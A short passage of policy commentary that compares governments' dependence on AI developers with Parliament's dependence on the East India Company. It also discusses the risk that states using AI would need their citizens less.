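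The comparison with the East India Company is more useful for understanding the government that is supposed to be in charge. Parliament relied on the Company for information and money, and nine years after the Regulating Act it could not get the directors to remove one official. The American government depends on developers to learn what their models can do, and its armed forces relied on Claude even while the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic. Parliament's experience suggests that a government should secure its own inspectors and alternative suppliers before it becomes too dependent on a company to risk a dispute with it.

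But the Company's history offers little guidance on a state that uses AI to depend less on its own people. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a government that taxes AI profits instead of wages and automates its police and army. In Mann's terms, it could reach everyone in its territory and would have much less need to negotiate with them. No government was close to this in 2026, because AI agents still needed too much human help. If Norway's experience is a guide, the limits on such a government would have to be in place before it stopped needing its citizens' taxes.
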